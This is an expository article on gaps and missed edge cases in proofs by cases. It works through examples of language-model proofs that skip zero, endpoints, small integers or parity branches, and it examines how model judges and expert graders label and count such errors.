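# Incomplete case analysis and missed edge cases in language-model proofs

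## What makes a case analysis complete?

A proof by cases, or case analysis, divides everything a theorem covers into groups and proves the theorem for each group separately. For example, a proof about all integers may treat the even ones first and then the odd ones. If the groups leave something out, the theorem has not been proved. This mistake is easy to miss because every line of the proof can still be correct. Students and professional mathematicians make it, and so do large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which now write long proofs in ordinary mathematical prose.

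### The rule and its two obligations

A theorem holds if its hypotheses imply that at least one of the conditions C₁, C₂, …, Cₖ holds, and if each Cᵢ, together with the hypotheses, implies the conclusion. For two conditions, *Proofs with cases*, part of a University of British Columbia textbook, states the logic as an equivalence: "if P or Q, then R" means the same as "if P then R, and if Q then R". The division into C₁, …, Cₖ is a case split, and each condition with its own proof is a branch. Inside a branch, the writer may use that branch's condition as an extra hypothesis but may not use anything derived in another branch, as Bruce Ikenaga points out in his Millersville University course notes.

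The writer of a proof by cases has to prove each branch and show that the split is exhaustive, meaning that the branches together cover everything the hypotheses allow. Almost all the text of a typical proof goes into the branches, and the coverage step is often left unstated. Usually that is fine. MIT OpenCourseWare (2015), in the text for a course on mathematics for computer science, notes that showing coverage is part of the argument but often obvious, because the cases have the form "P" and "not P". Cheung remarks in *Proof by cases* that the last condition is very often just the negation of all the earlier ones. The split is then exhaustive by construction. Still, UBC counts being sure of having found all the cases among the hardest parts of the method.

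Sometimes the whole proof depends on the cases covering every possibility. The MIT OpenCourseWare text gives the example that any six people include three who have all met one another or three who are all strangers. The proof picks one person, x, and splits into two cases: at least three of the other five have met x, or at least three have not. In the first case, if any two of the people who have met x have also met each other, those two and x have all met. Otherwise, the people who have met x are all strangers to one another, and there are at least three of them. The second case is the same with "met" and "not met" exchanged, and the MIT text writes it out in full.

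The proof uses the number six only in the coverage step, where the five people other than x fall into two groups, so one group has at least three members. With five people in total, the four others may split two and two, and then neither branch applies. Both branches are still valid, but the theorem is false for five people. If five people sit round a table and each has met only their two neighbours, no three have all met and no three are all strangers. A writer who skipped the coverage step would therefore never use the hypothesis that there are six people.

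### Gaps and overlaps

East Carolina University's *Proof by cases* gives a shorter example, proving that n² ≥ n for every integer n using three cases.

- If n ≤ −1, then n² is at least 0 and n is negative, so n² ≥ n.
- If n = 0, both sides equal 0.
- If n ≥ 1, multiplying both sides of n ≥ 1 by the positive number n gives n² ≥ n.

Every integer satisfies one of these conditions, so the proof is complete. Without the case n = 0, the two remaining arguments are still correct, but they prove n² ≥ n only for nonzero integers, which is a weaker theorem with an unstated hypothesis. In general, without the coverage step, the branches prove the conclusion only for objects that satisfy C₁ or C₂ or … or Cₖ.

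Overlap between cases does not make a proof incomplete. Cheung describes the cases as "not necessarily disjoint", and an object that falls into two cases simply gets two proofs when one would be enough. Ikenaga's notes at Millersville University contain an example, a proof of Rolle's theorem. The theorem says that if a function is continuous on an interval, differentiable inside it and zero at both ends, then its derivative is zero somewhere between the ends. The proof's cases are that the function is zero everywhere on the interval, that it is positive somewhere, and that it is negative somewhere. If it is positive somewhere, it reaches a maximum inside the interval, and the derivative is zero there. If it is negative somewhere, the same is true of a minimum. The sine function over one full period belongs to both of the last two cases, and either argument proves the theorem for it.

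Splitting functions into "always positive", "always zero" and "always negative" is incomplete because the sine function fits none of these cases. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses this split to illustrate "Wrong Division", one of ten error types into which it sorts the faults in proofs by ten language models. The definition covers cases that miss a legitimate possibility and also cases that overlap. Counting overlap as an error seems too strict for proofs. Overlap matters in a counting problem, where adding up the sizes of overlapping cases counts some objects twice, but in a proof by cases it can only make the proof longer. A tally of "Wrong Division" could therefore include some proofs whose cases cover every possibility.

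### Generic, edge and degenerate cases

The writer stated the splits in the examples so far, but many gaps come from unstated splits, which arise when a step in the argument works for most objects and fails for a few. Someone who solves x² = 3x by dividing both sides by x gets x = 3 and loses the solution x = 0. Dividing by x is valid only when x ≠ 0, so the step implicitly splits the numbers into zero and nonzero, and the argument covers only the nonzero case.

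The generic case is the typical situation, in which no quantity is zero, no two objects coincide and no value is extreme. An edge case is a value or situation at the limit of what the hypotheses allow, such as an endpoint of an interval, zero, equality in an inequality, or the smallest permitted integer. The geometric version is a degenerate configuration, in which points coincide or line up, lines are parallel, or a figure collapses. For example, "the line through A and B" is a single line only if A and B are different points. If they coincide, infinitely many lines pass through them, so a proof that uses "the line through A and B" needs the condition that A and B differ, which is called a nondegeneracy condition.

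Guo and colleagues have a separate error type, "Boundary Neglect", for proofs that ignore endpoints or limiting situations and so work only away from them. Their example is the claim that the square root function is differentiable on the interval from 0 to 1, made without checking 0. The claim is correct away from 0, where the derivative is 1/(2√x). Checking 0 would have shown that the claim is false, because the slope of the line from the origin to the point (h, √h) is 1/√h, which grows without limit as h approaches 0.

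### What may be true of a missed case

When a proof misses a case, the theorem may be false in that case, or it may be true and trivial to prove. For example, a proof that n² ≥ n might omit n = 0, where the inequality holds because both sides are 0. A more awkward possibility is that the theorem is true in the missed case but the existing argument doesn't work there.

Consider the claim that n⁴ + 4ⁿ is composite (that is, not prime) for every integer n ≥ 2. If n is even, both terms are even, so the sum is an even number greater than 2 and the claim holds. This is the easy branch. A proof that stops here, or adds that odd n is similar, has missed nearly all of the problem. For n = 3 the sum is 81 + 64 = 145, and parity gives no help. The odd branch needs a factorisation. Write n = 2k + 1 and b = 2ᵏ, so that 4ⁿ = 4b⁴. Then

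n⁴ + 4b⁴ = (n² + 2nb + 2b²)(n² − 2nb + 2b²).

The smaller factor equals (n − b)² + b². Since n is odd and at least 3, b is at least 2, so this factor is at least 4 and the product is composite. For n = 3 the factors are 29 and 5.

The same claim would be false if it were stated for n ≥ 1, because 1⁴ + 4¹ = 5 is prime. The factorisation still holds at n = 1, but the smaller factor is 1. A proof that verified the factorisation but never checked the size of that factor would read just as well as the correct one.

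In all three situations the proof fails to establish the theorem as stated, but the repairs differ greatly. A trivial case needs one more line. A case that needs a new idea may take more work than everything already written. If the theorem is false in the missed case, the proof can't be repaired and the statement has to change. In contest problems that begin "Prove that", the organisers have normally made sure the statement is true, so false missed cases occur mostly in lemmas the solver invented, or in problems that begin "Determine all", where the solver supplies the answer as well as the proof. A reader has to work out the missed case to tell whether the omission is trivial or fatal.

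### How graders score model-written proofs

A program can mark a problem with a numerical answer by comparing the model's answer with the known one. This does not work for proofs, because many proof problems have no final answer, and where one exists, a model can reach it through an invalid argument. The most trusted judges are therefore still experts with serious competition or research experience who read the proof.

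Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) describe a typical arrangement in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*. They collected 145 problems from six competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad and its American counterpart, the USAMO, and had three language models each write one proof per problem, 435 in all. Five experts gave each proof a whole number of points from 0 to 7, the scale that most of these contests use. They used a marking scheme for each problem that lists what earns and loses points. For one USAMO 2025 problem about polynomials, the scheme has four checkpoints worth 1, 2, 2 and 2 points, followed by deductions and caps (for example, at most 5 points if a central lemma is flawed) and a list of things that earn nothing, such as working through specific examples only. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, drafted the schemes, and the experts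 judged about 85% of them reasonable and of high quality. The experts could depart from a scheme when a proof took a valid route that the scheme did not cover.

Expert marking is slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use a model grader, a language model that reads the proof and returns a score or a verdict. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) distinguish two settings. In the "Full" setting, the grader receives the problem, the candidate proof, a marking scheme and a reference solution (a known correct proof). In the "Blind" setting, it receives only the problem and the candidate proof. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, a marking scheme helped graders more than a reference solution did. Researchers then compare the grader's results with those of experts. A grader is over-crediting when it gives a proof more points than the experts do.

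Expert graders also disagree with one another. Ospanov and colleagues planted errors in correct solutions to the six USAMO 2025 problems and had two annotators grade the resulting 48 proofs independently. The annotators gave identical grades to 58% of the proofs and were within one point of each other on 85%. In Ma and colleagues' study, 87.5% of the grades on proofs marked by more than one expert were within a point before discussion settled the differences. The deduction for a missing case varies between grading schemes, but a one-point deduction is no larger than ordinary disagreement between competent markers.

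Scores of this kind can rank models, and they can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, a training method that makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model this way on about 5,000 olympiad-style problems. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a 0-to-7 marking scheme for each problem. During training, the small model wrote 16 proofs per problem, GPT-OSS-20B scored each proof against the scheme, and the training algorithm pushed the small model towards proofs that scored better than the others for the same problem. Each batch of 64 problems produced 1,024 proofs, far more than a panel of experts could read at that pace. The researchers chose GPT-OSS-20B partly because it answered faster than a related model six times its size and did nearly as well in preliminary tests.

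Some training set-ups use a coarser scale. The default rubric in *PAPO* (2026), adapted from the one used for DeepSeekMath-V2, an earlier proof-writing model, allows only three scores: 1 for a completely correct solution, 0.5 for one that is generally correct "but with some details omitted or minor errors", and 0 for one with fatal errors or severe omissions. A grader that notices a missing case has to decide whether it is an omitted detail or a severe omission. This is easy for n = 0 in the proof that n² ≥ n. For the odd branch of n⁴ + 4ⁿ, the grader has to recognise that the branch needs an argument the proof doesn't contain.

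## Which boundary values, small integers and parity branches do models skip?

In algebra, analysis and number theory proofs, models usually omit a case at one identifiable line. The missing case is usually an edge case, such as an endpoint or zero, or one of the possible remainders on division by 2 or 3.

### Endpoints and infinite ends

Guo and colleagues print a proof by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, that goes wrong at the ends of an interval. The problem concerns a twice continuously differentiable function f that is zero at 0 and at 1 and positive in between. The task is to prove that

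∫₀¹ |f″/f| dx ≥ 4.

The model sets h = ln f, which gives f″/f = h″ + (h′)². It then claims that the integral of (h′)² is at least 4 and finishes with the chain

∫₀¹ |f″/f| dx ≥ ∫₀¹ (h′)² dx ≥ 4.

At both endpoints f is zero, so ln f is undefined there and h′ = f′/f can grow without limit nearby. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which judged the proofs, labeled the error "Boundary Neglect" and cited f(x) = sin πx as a case where the integral of (h′)² is infinite. This function also disproves the chain of inequalities. Since f″ = −π²f, the left-hand side is π², or about 9.87, but the chain requires it to be infinite. The true integral is finite because h″ and (h′)² grow without limit in opposite directions and cancel, but the proof omitted h″.

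"Boundary Neglect" is a mild label for this. Dropping h″ has no justification in the middle of the interval either, because wherever the graph of f is a slanted straight line, f″ is zero and (h′)² is positive. Checking the endpoints would have exposed the bad step, but repairing the proof takes a different argument. A short one starts from the maximum M of f, reached at a point c. By the mean value theorem, f has slope M/c somewhere before c and slope −M/(1 − c) somewhere after it. The integral of |f″| is at least the change between these slopes, M/c + M/(1 − c). Since f never exceeds M, dividing by f gives at least as much as dividing by M, so

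∫₀¹ |f″/f| dx ≥ 1/c + 1/(1 − c) = 1/(c(1 − c)) ≥ 4.

Models can also skip one side of an unbounded range. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 and other recent models on university-level proofs. One error it lists is replacing the condition |x| > M with x > M, which drops the case x → −∞. The first condition is used to define a limit in both directions, where f tends to 0 if, for every ε > 0, some M makes |f(x)| < ε whenever |x| > M. With x > M instead, the function e⁻ˣ would meet the definition, although it grows without bound as x → −∞. The paper classifies this error as misreading the problem, so a count of "missing cases" would not include it.

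### Zero and equality

Dividing x² = 3x by x loses the solution x = 0, and the same mistake can lose a solution to a functional equation. Suppose a problem asks for all functions f from the real numbers to the real numbers that satisfy f(x + y) = f(x)f(y) for all x and y. Setting y = 0 gives f(x) = f(x)f(0). A solver who then divides by f(x) to get f(0) = 1 loses the function that is zero everywhere. That function satisfies the equation, so both the proof and the final answer are wrong. A complete proof needs two cases. Either f(x) = 0 for every x, which is one solution, or f(x) ≠ 0 for at least one x, and dividing by f(x) at that x gives f(0) = 1.

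Equality is the edge case of every strict inequality, since a proof of A ≥ B does not yet give A > B. Among the failures that Guo and colleagues print is an attempt by Gemini 2.5 Pro to prove that, for all x > 0,

eˣ ln x + 2eˣ⁻¹/x > 1.

After a long analysis, the model arrived at "≥ 1", with equality apparently possible. It wrote that it could not prove the strict inequality but still gave it as its final answer.

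In this problem, excluding equality takes only one more observation, but the problem has to be set up for it. Multiplying by xe⁻ˣ, which is positive, turns the claim into

x ln x > xe⁻ˣ − 2/e.

The left side has a minimum of −1/e, reached only at x = 1/e. The right side has a maximum of −1/e, reached only at x = 1. So the left side is always at least as large as the right, and equality is impossible because x would have to be both 1/e and 1. A proof that compares the two extreme values without checking where they occur establishes only "≥".

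### Small integers and the start of an induction

Mathematical induction proves a claim for n = 1 (the base), then shows that if the claim holds for some n, it also holds for n + 1 (the step). Together they prove the claim for every positive integer, provided the step works for every n from 1 onward. In the following induction, the step fails for at least one n.

Claim: 2ⁿ > n² for every positive integer n.

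- Base: 2¹ = 2 and 1² = 1, so the claim holds for n = 1.
- Step: suppose 2ⁿ > n². Then 2ⁿ⁺¹ = 2 · 2ⁿ > 2n² ≥ (n + 1)², so the claim holds for n + 1.

The base is correct. The trouble is in the last inequality of the step, 2n² ≥ (n + 1)². The difference between the two sides is

2n² − (n + 1)² = n² − 2n − 1 = (n − 1)² − 2,

which is −2 for n = 1, −1 for n = 2, and positive from n = 3. The step therefore cannot get from 1 to 2, or from 2 to 3. From n = 3 it is valid, but it needs a true starting value, and 3 and 4 do not supply one.

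| n | 2ⁿ | n² | Is 2ⁿ > n²? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | yes |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | no |
| 3 | 8 | 9 | no |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | no |
| 5 | 32 | 25 | yes |
| 6 | 64 | 36 | yes |

The claim is true for n = 1 and for every n ≥ 5, and a correct induction for the large values starts at 5. The inductive step works from n = 3, but the claim is false there, so a writer has to check the base case as well as the step before choosing where to start.

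An almost identical gap can be harmless. The inequality 3ⁿ > n² is true for every positive integer n. The inductive step needs 3n² ≥ (n + 1)², which fails at n = 1 (3 < 4) but holds from n = 2. The step therefore doesn't prove the case n = 2 from n = 1, but checking n = 2 directly (9 > 4) completes the proof.

Any proof of a false claim must contain an error, which could easily be a skipped case. *QEDBench*, a benchmark of university-level proofs, includes a problem about minimum spanning trees (the sets of links with the lowest total weight that connect every point of a network). The problem asks for proofs of two implications, one of which is false, and several models claimed to prove the false one. *QEDBENCH* (2026) reports that an expert gave Claude Sonnet 4.5's proof a score of zero because either it relied on invented facts or "the enumeration of cases was not exhaustive". The expert's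 comment does not specify which.

A clearer example comes from o3-mini-high, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025. The author of the blog Lemmata gave it the first problem of the 2024 Putnam Competition, a mathematics contest for university students in North America. The problem asks for which positive integers n there are positive integers a, b and c with

2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ.

The Mathematical Association of America's *2024 Putnam Solutions* (2026) gives n = 1 as the only answer, with a = 1, b = 2, c = 2 as an example. One can rule out larger n by dividing a, b and c by their greatest common divisor and then looking at powers of 2.

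- Since 2aⁿ and 4cⁿ are even, 3bⁿ is even, and so b is even.
- If n ≥ 2, then 3bⁿ and 4cⁿ are multiples of 4. So 2aⁿ is a multiple of 4, and a is even.
- If n ≥ 3, then 2aⁿ and 3bⁿ are multiples of 8. So 4cⁿ is a multiple of 8, and c is even.

Now 2 divides all three numbers, a contradiction. The argument is complete for n ≥ 3, but o3-mini-high claimed it for n ≥ 2.

The last step fails at n = 2, because b being even makes 3b² a multiple of 4 but not necessarily of 8. Writing a = 2x and b = 2y turns the equation into 2x² + 3y² = c², and nothing so far prevents c from being odd. Lemmata therefore handles n = 2 separately, using remainders on division by 3. The equation 2a² + 3b² = 4c² implies that 2a² and c² leave the same remainder. A square leaves remainder 0 or 1, so 2a² leaves 0 or 2. Both remainders must then be 0, so 3 divides a and c. Then 2a² and 4c² are multiples of 9, so 3b² is too,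 and 3 also divides b. This again contradicts the assumption that a, b and c have no common factor.

One of the two solutions from MAA works only modulo powers of 2. Since a and b are even, c must be odd, so y must be odd too. Odd squares leave remainder 1 when divided by 8, so 2x² = c² − 3y² leaves the same remainder as 1 − 3 = −2, which is 6. Then x² would leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, which is impossible for a square.

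The parity argument is the natural place to begin, and Lemmata remarks that nobody working through it thinks of it as "the n≥3 case". The condition on n enters only at the third step, and the first two steps work for n = 2. When asked about n = 2 alone, o3-mini-high produced the correct argument with division by 3, so it had the mathematics it needed. The omission also didn't affect the final answer, n = 1, which is correct. In a fresh chat, o3-mini-high gave its own faulty proof a perfect score four times out of four, while DeepSeek-R1 found the error in two of four attempts.

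### Parity and other remainders

A proof can miss a parity case because the writer never tries a number from it. Guo and colleagues define the error type "Over Generalization" with the example of checking a claim for n = 1, 3 and 5 and then declaring it true for all positive integers. All three numbers are odd, so the check can miss a failure at even n. For example, 2ⁿ + 1 is divisible by 3 for n = 1, 3 and 5, where it equals 3, 9 and 33, but not for n = 2, where it equals 5. Since 2 ≡ −1 (mod 3), 2ⁿ + 1 ≡ (−1)ⁿ + 1 (mod 3), which is 0 for odd n and 2 for even n. A general proof that replaced (−1)ⁿ with −1 would skip the even case.

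Remainder cases can also be hidden inside a construction. *ComBench* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) prints a GPT-5.5 solution to the last problem of the 2022 International Mathematical Olympiad. The task is to find the smallest possible number of uphill paths on an n × n board filled with the numbers from 1 to n². An uphill path starts at a cell whose number is smaller than those of all its neighbours and moves through adjacent cells with increasing numbers.

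GPT-5.5 correctly proves that there are always at least 2n(n − 1) + 1 paths. To show that some board has exactly that many, it needs a set of cells, no two of them adjacent, whose removal leaves the rest of the board connected and without closed loops. The proof relies on the claim that "[s]uch a set exists for every rectangular grid" and on a "standard zig-zag deletion pattern" that deletes one cell from each 2 × 2 square. Zhang and colleagues criticise the proof for neither specifying which cells the pattern deletes nor verifying the pattern.

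The recipe works on small boards. For n = 2, removing any one cell leaves a path of three. For n = 3, removing the middle cells of the top and bottom rows leaves an H shape. In both cases each 2 × 2 square loses exactly one cell. From n = 4 onward, the recipe taken literally is impossible. Some 2 × 2 square has no cells on the border, so the set must include a non-border cell. The four 2 × 2 squares containing that cell can lose no other cell, so all eight cells around it remain and form a closed loop. On a looser reading, in which a square may lose two diagonally opposite cells, the recipe doesn't determine a pattern.

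Counting shows why one uniform pattern cannot simply run to the edge of every board. Suppose the set has s cells, of which k are corners and b lie elsewhere on the border. The board has 2n(n − 1) pairs of adjacent cells, and removing the set destroys 4s − b − 2k of them. A connected arrangement without loops has one fewer adjacent pair than it has cells, and this gives

(n − 1)² = 3s − b − 2k.

So b + 2k must be a multiple of 3 when n leaves remainder 1 on division by 3, and must leave remainder 2 otherwise. The treatment of the border has to change with n, but the phrase "for every rectangular grid" covers all these boards at once. The formula in GPT-5.5's answer is still the correct minimum.

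### When the hypotheses rule out the missing case

A reader has to check that the hypotheses allow a case before calling it missing. The other "Boundary Neglect" proof printed by Guo and colleagues shows how easy it is to get this check wrong. The problem defines an isosceles trapezoid as a trapezoid with two equal non-parallel sides and asks for a proof that its base angles are equal. OpenAI's o4-mini takes AB parallel to CD with AD = BC, and drops perpendiculars from D and C to the line AB, meeting it at E and F. The right triangles ADE and BCF have equal hypotenuses, AD and BC, and equal legs, DE and CF, so they are congruent. The model concludes that the angles at A and B are equal.

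The judge model flagged a missing case: if the angle at A is 90°, then E coincides with A and triangle ADE is degenerate. According to its critique, the theorem still holds in this case because BC must also be perpendicular to AB. But AD and BC would then be parallel, which the problem's definition of an isosceles trapezoid rules out, though a definition that included rectangles would allow it. The proof therefore lacks at most a remark explaining why the case can't occur.

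A more serious gap is that the model equates angle DAE with the base angle DAB on the grounds that E lies on the line AB. If E lies on the far side of A from B, angle DAE is 180° minus the base angle. In a slanted parallelogram, one of the two perpendiculars lands between A and B and the other lands outside. The triangles are still congruent, but the angles at A and B are different. The proof never uses the hypothesis that AD and BC are not parallel, so the same argument would prove a false theorem about parallelograms. In the printed comment, the judge mentions only the right angle.

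A similar false alarm concerns the sign of a common difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro assumed that an infinite arithmetic sequence starting at 1 has a positive common difference d, and the judge objected that d is only given as rational and could be negative. However, the problem also states that 1 is the smallest element of a set containing 1, 1 + d, 1 + 2d and so on, so d cannot be negative. The model gave a poor reason for a true statement but did not miss a case.

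### Newer models

Most of these examples come from models released in 2025, and newer models do better on elementary material. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*, each from the definitions, postulates and earlier propositions. Three runs of Claude Opus 4.6 produced 26 confirmed errors of all kinds in 1,395 proofs. No proposition had an error in all three runs, so these look more like lapses than missing knowledge, much as o3-mini-high could handle n = 2 when asked about it directly. The errors fell mostly on complex propositions, whose human proofs average 755 words in the standard English translation, against 314 for the whole work.

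Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each proved the same propositions once, and an AI judge found no errors in either set. For the Opus runs, two human experts also reviewed every proof the judge had marked as wrong and a sample of those that took a different route from Euclid's. But the published counts for the two newer models come from the AI check alone, so a proof with a missing case the judge overlooked would still count as correct.

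## How common are missing cases in model-written proofs?

The closest thing to a count of missing cases comes from RFMDataset, the collection of proof problems from which Guo and colleagues drew their examples. Two of its error labels concern cases, and a judge model rarely applied either. The label counts don't directly measure how often proofs miss cases, because a missing case can fall under several other labels, and at least one proof with a case label has a complete case split.

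### Two labels in RFMDataset

RFMDataset contains 200 problems, of which 52 are at middle-school level, 88 at high-school level and 60 at undergraduate level. Most come from exams and internet sources, and about a tenth come from competitions. Ten models released by mid-2025 each wrote one proof per problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro read each proof and answered yes or no for each error type. A proof could receive several error labels, and one was enough to count it as incorrect. By this standard, each model proved between 14% and 59.5% of the problems, and 1,418 of the 2,000 proofs were incorrect.

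The two case labels are "Wrong Division", for faulty case splits, and "Boundary Neglect", for ignored endpoints and limiting cases. Guo and colleagues later repeated the grading with GPT-5 as the judge. The table gives the share of incorrect proofs that received each label, averaged over the ten models.

| Label | Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | GPT-5 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete Proof | 54% | 74% |
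| Logic Violation | 44% | 48% |
| Vague Argument | 32% | 64% |
| Hidden Assumption | 28% | 65% |
| Others | 13% | 11% |
| Invalid Construction | 8% | 15% |
| Over Generalization | 7% | 16% |
| **Boundary Neglect** | **7%** | **13%** |
| Circular Reasoning | 5% | 3% |
| Transformation Error | 3% | 11% |
| **Wrong Division** | **1%** | **4%** |

The columns add up to far more than 100% because Gemini assigned each incorrect proof about two labels on average and GPT-5 assigned more than three. The percentages imply that Gemini applied "Wrong Division" to between 20 and 26 of the 2,000 proofs and "Boundary Neglect" to about 100. GPT-5 applied them to about 50 and 170, respectively.

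Guo and colleagues call the two distributions highly similar. They are similar in which labels are common and which are rare, since the same four labels are the most common with both judges, but the measured rate of missing cases roughly doubles with the choice of judge. Gemini also applied "Wrong Division" to none of the proofs by two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of which was the judge itself. GPT-5 applied the label to 6% and 2% of the proofs it failed from those two versions.

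With Gemini as judge, "Boundary Neglect" appeared in 12% of incorrect proofs on the easiest of the four difficulty levels and 7% on each of the others. This may be because models usually find a workable argument for an easy problem, so when a proof fails, a neglected endpoint is more likely to be the cause. But the stronger models failed few easy problems, so a handful of proofs can move the average.

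### Missing cases under other labels

Some of RFMDataset's other labels also cover missing cases. The instructions to the judge list a missing base case, such as n = 1 in an induction, under "Incomplete Proof". Checking only odd values of n counts as "Over Generalization", and defining a function as 1/x on all real numbers without dealing with x = 0 counts as "Invalid Construction". A proof that divides by x without excluding zero could reasonably receive "Hidden Assumption". Counting only "Wrong Division" and "Boundary Neglect" would leave out many of the small integers, zeros and parity branches that models skip.

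The printed examples are also scattered across categories. Gemini 2.5 Pro's failure to rule out equality in a strict inequality appears under "Hidden Assumption", and the mistaken objection that an arithmetic sequence might have a negative common difference under "Circular Reasoning".

A proof by DeepSeek-R1 shows a gap in the cases with neither case label. The problem takes two points on the parabola y = x² + bx − 1/4, both to the left of its axis of symmetry x = −b/2. Their x-coordinates are integers x₁ < x₂, and the task is to prove that x₁ − x₂ + y₁ − y₂ > 0. The left side factors as

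(x₁ − x₂)(1 + x₁ + x₂ + b).

The first factor is negative, so the proof must show that x₁ + x₂ < −b − 1. DeepSeek-R1 derives x₁ + x₂ ≤ −b − 1 from the fact that x₁ + x₂ is an integer less than −b. It then infers that the inequality is strict because x₁ and x₂ are different.

An integer less than −b must be at most −b − 1 if b is an integer, but the problem allows any real b. If b = −6.4, then −b is 6.4 and −b − 1 is 5.4, and the integer 6 is less than the first but greater than the second. The step therefore covers only integer values of b. The judge noticed that b need not be an integer and labeled the error "Logic Violation" and "Transformation Error". Both labels are defensible, but someone who used them to count missing cases would overlook this proof.

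The repair takes one line and needs no cases. Since x₁ and x₂ are integers with x₁ < x₂, we have x₁ ≤ x₂ − 1, so x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2x₂ − 1 < −b − 1. The inequality DeepSeek-R1 tried to prove is true for every real b, and only its justification was too narrow. The judge's counterexample uses x₁ = x₂ = 3, which the hypothesis x₁ < x₂ rules out.

The "Incomplete Proof" category probably contains the most missing cases because it is so broad and so common, but it also contains false alarms. Guo and colleagues describe Gemini as mostly accurate but overly strict. In one example they print, Gemini marked a correct proof of the divisibility test for 11 as incomplete because it used a standard fact, that congruent numbers have congruent powers, which the problem statement had not supplied. The judge's form, as printed in the paper, also lists "Vague Argument" twice and omits "Incomplete Proof". This may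 be only a typing error in the paper, but it leaves some doubt about how the judge recorded its most frequent label.

To check the judge, the researchers graded 240 of the proofs themselves and compared their verdicts with Gemini's. The Matthews correlation coefficient was 87.61%, where 100% means perfect agreement and 0% means agreement no better than chance. That is high, but it covers only the overall pass or fail verdicts. If Gemini and the researchers both failed a proof, that counts as agreement even if Gemini's reason was wrong. The shares in the table have no comparable published check.

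### A complete split labeled "Wrong Division"

Guo and colleagues give two examples of "Wrong Division". One, a proof by o4-mini about angles in a circle, does miss a case, because it works only if the centre lies inside the angle. The other, a proof by DeepSeek-R1, covers every case.

The problem gives two continuous functions f and g from the interval [0, 1] to itself, with f increasing, and asks for a proof that

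∫₀¹ f(g(x)) dx ≤ ∫₀¹ f(x) dx + ∫₀¹ g(x) dx.

DeepSeek-R1 tries to show that f(g(x)) ≤ f(x) + g(x) at every point x, and then integrates. It uses two cases.

- If g(x) ≤ x, then f(g(x)) ≤ f(x) because f is increasing, and adding g(x), which is not negative, keeps the inequality true.
- If g(x) > x, then f(g(x)) ≤ 1, and the proof states that 1 ≤ f(x) + g(x).

DeepSeek-R1's case split is exhaustive because it fixes a point x and compares two numbers, and g(x) is either at most x or greater than x. The printed annotation rejects the split because g may be above x in some places and below it in others. That would be a good objection to a proof that divided functions into those always above x and those always below it.

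The mistake is the claim 1 ≤ f(x) + g(x), which the proof does not justify. Take f(t) = √t and let g(x) = 1/4 for all x. At x = 0 the second case applies, since 1/4 > 0, but f(0) + g(0) = 1/4. The inequality that the proof needs at every point also fails here, because f(g(0)) = √(1/4) = 1/2 is greater than 1/4, so a different case split would not fix the proof. The original inequality still holds for these functions, with 1/2 on the left and 2/3 + 1/4 = 11/12 on the right.

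A correct proof compares f(g(x)) with the whole integral of f instead of its value at x. Let y be any number in [0, 1]. From y to 1, the function f is at least f(y), so

∫₀¹ f(t) dt ≥ (1 − y)f(y) = f(y) − y·f(y) ≥ f(y) − y,

where the last step uses f(y) ≤ 1. Setting y = g(x) gives f(g(x)) ≤ g(x) + ∫₀¹ f(t) dt for every x, and integrating over x proves the theorem.

The overall verdict is still right because the proof was incorrect, but the diagnosis is wrong. Gemini applied "Wrong Division" to only 20 to 26 proofs, so a few such mistakes would noticeably change the share. The 1% is therefore not a safe minimum.

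### Competition proofs graded by experts

Human experts are a natural alternative to a judge model, but the two large expert-graded studies from 2025 did not set out to count missing cases. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, gave the six problems of the USAMO 2025 to eleven models, which attempted each problem four times. Two experts graded each of the 264 solutions. They recorded the first incorrect or inadequately explained step and assigned it to one of four classes:

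- logic, for fallacies and unjustified leaps;
- assumption, for unproven or incorrect assumptions;
- creativity, for a fundamentally wrong approach;
- algebra or arithmetic, for miscalculations.

Logic errors were the most common. None of the four classes is specific to missing cases, but the published example of a logic error is a missing case. It comes from Claude 3.7's attempt at the second problem, which amounts to proving that if a polynomial has n distinct nonzero real roots, then for any k < n one can choose k of them so that the product of the factors x − r, over the chosen roots r, has no zero coefficients.

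Claude fixes k − 1 of the roots and notes that at least two candidates remain for the last one. It argues that two candidates cannot both make the same coefficient zero, and it concludes that some candidate leaves every coefficient nonzero. This overlooks the possibility that the candidates fail at different coefficients. For example, suppose the polynomial has roots 1, 2, −3 and −2/3, and k = 3. If the fixed roots are 1 and 2, the two candidates give

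(x − 1)(x − 2)(x + 3) = x³ − 7x + 6,

(x − 1)(x − 2)(x + 2/3) = x³ − (7/3)x² + 4/3.

The first product has no x² term and the second has no x term, so neither candidate works. The claim is still true, because the roots 1, −3 and −2/3 give a product with no zero coefficients. A correct proof has to choose the fixed roots more carefully or handle the omitted case separately. Petrov and colleagues describe the error as generalising an argument about one index to all indices. That description is accurate, but the error appears in the totals only as another logic error.

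Recording only the first error in a solution hides any later ones. A solution with a wrong sum on its third line and a missing case n = 2 on its last line counts only as an arithmetic error. This matters especially for the USAMO solutions because most of them broke down early. The best model averaged 12.6 points out of 42, and seven of the eleven averaged 2 points or less. A missing case hardly matters in a solution that never had a workable approach. The experts also noticed that models often extended patterns from small numbers to untested larger ones without proof, but they did not count how often this happened.

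The share of correct proofs is much higher, about 43%, in *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025). The corpus contains 5,062 proofs by six models for 1,010 competition problems. Thirteen judges, all former International Mathematical Olympiad participants or finalists in their countries' selection for it, marked the proofs as correct or incorrect and gave short written reasons.

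The corpus has no error categories, so it provides no figure for missing cases. Someone could get one by sorting the written reasons, but that count might miss proofs that skip a trivial case, because the grading instructions defined how much a proof could omit and still be marked correct.

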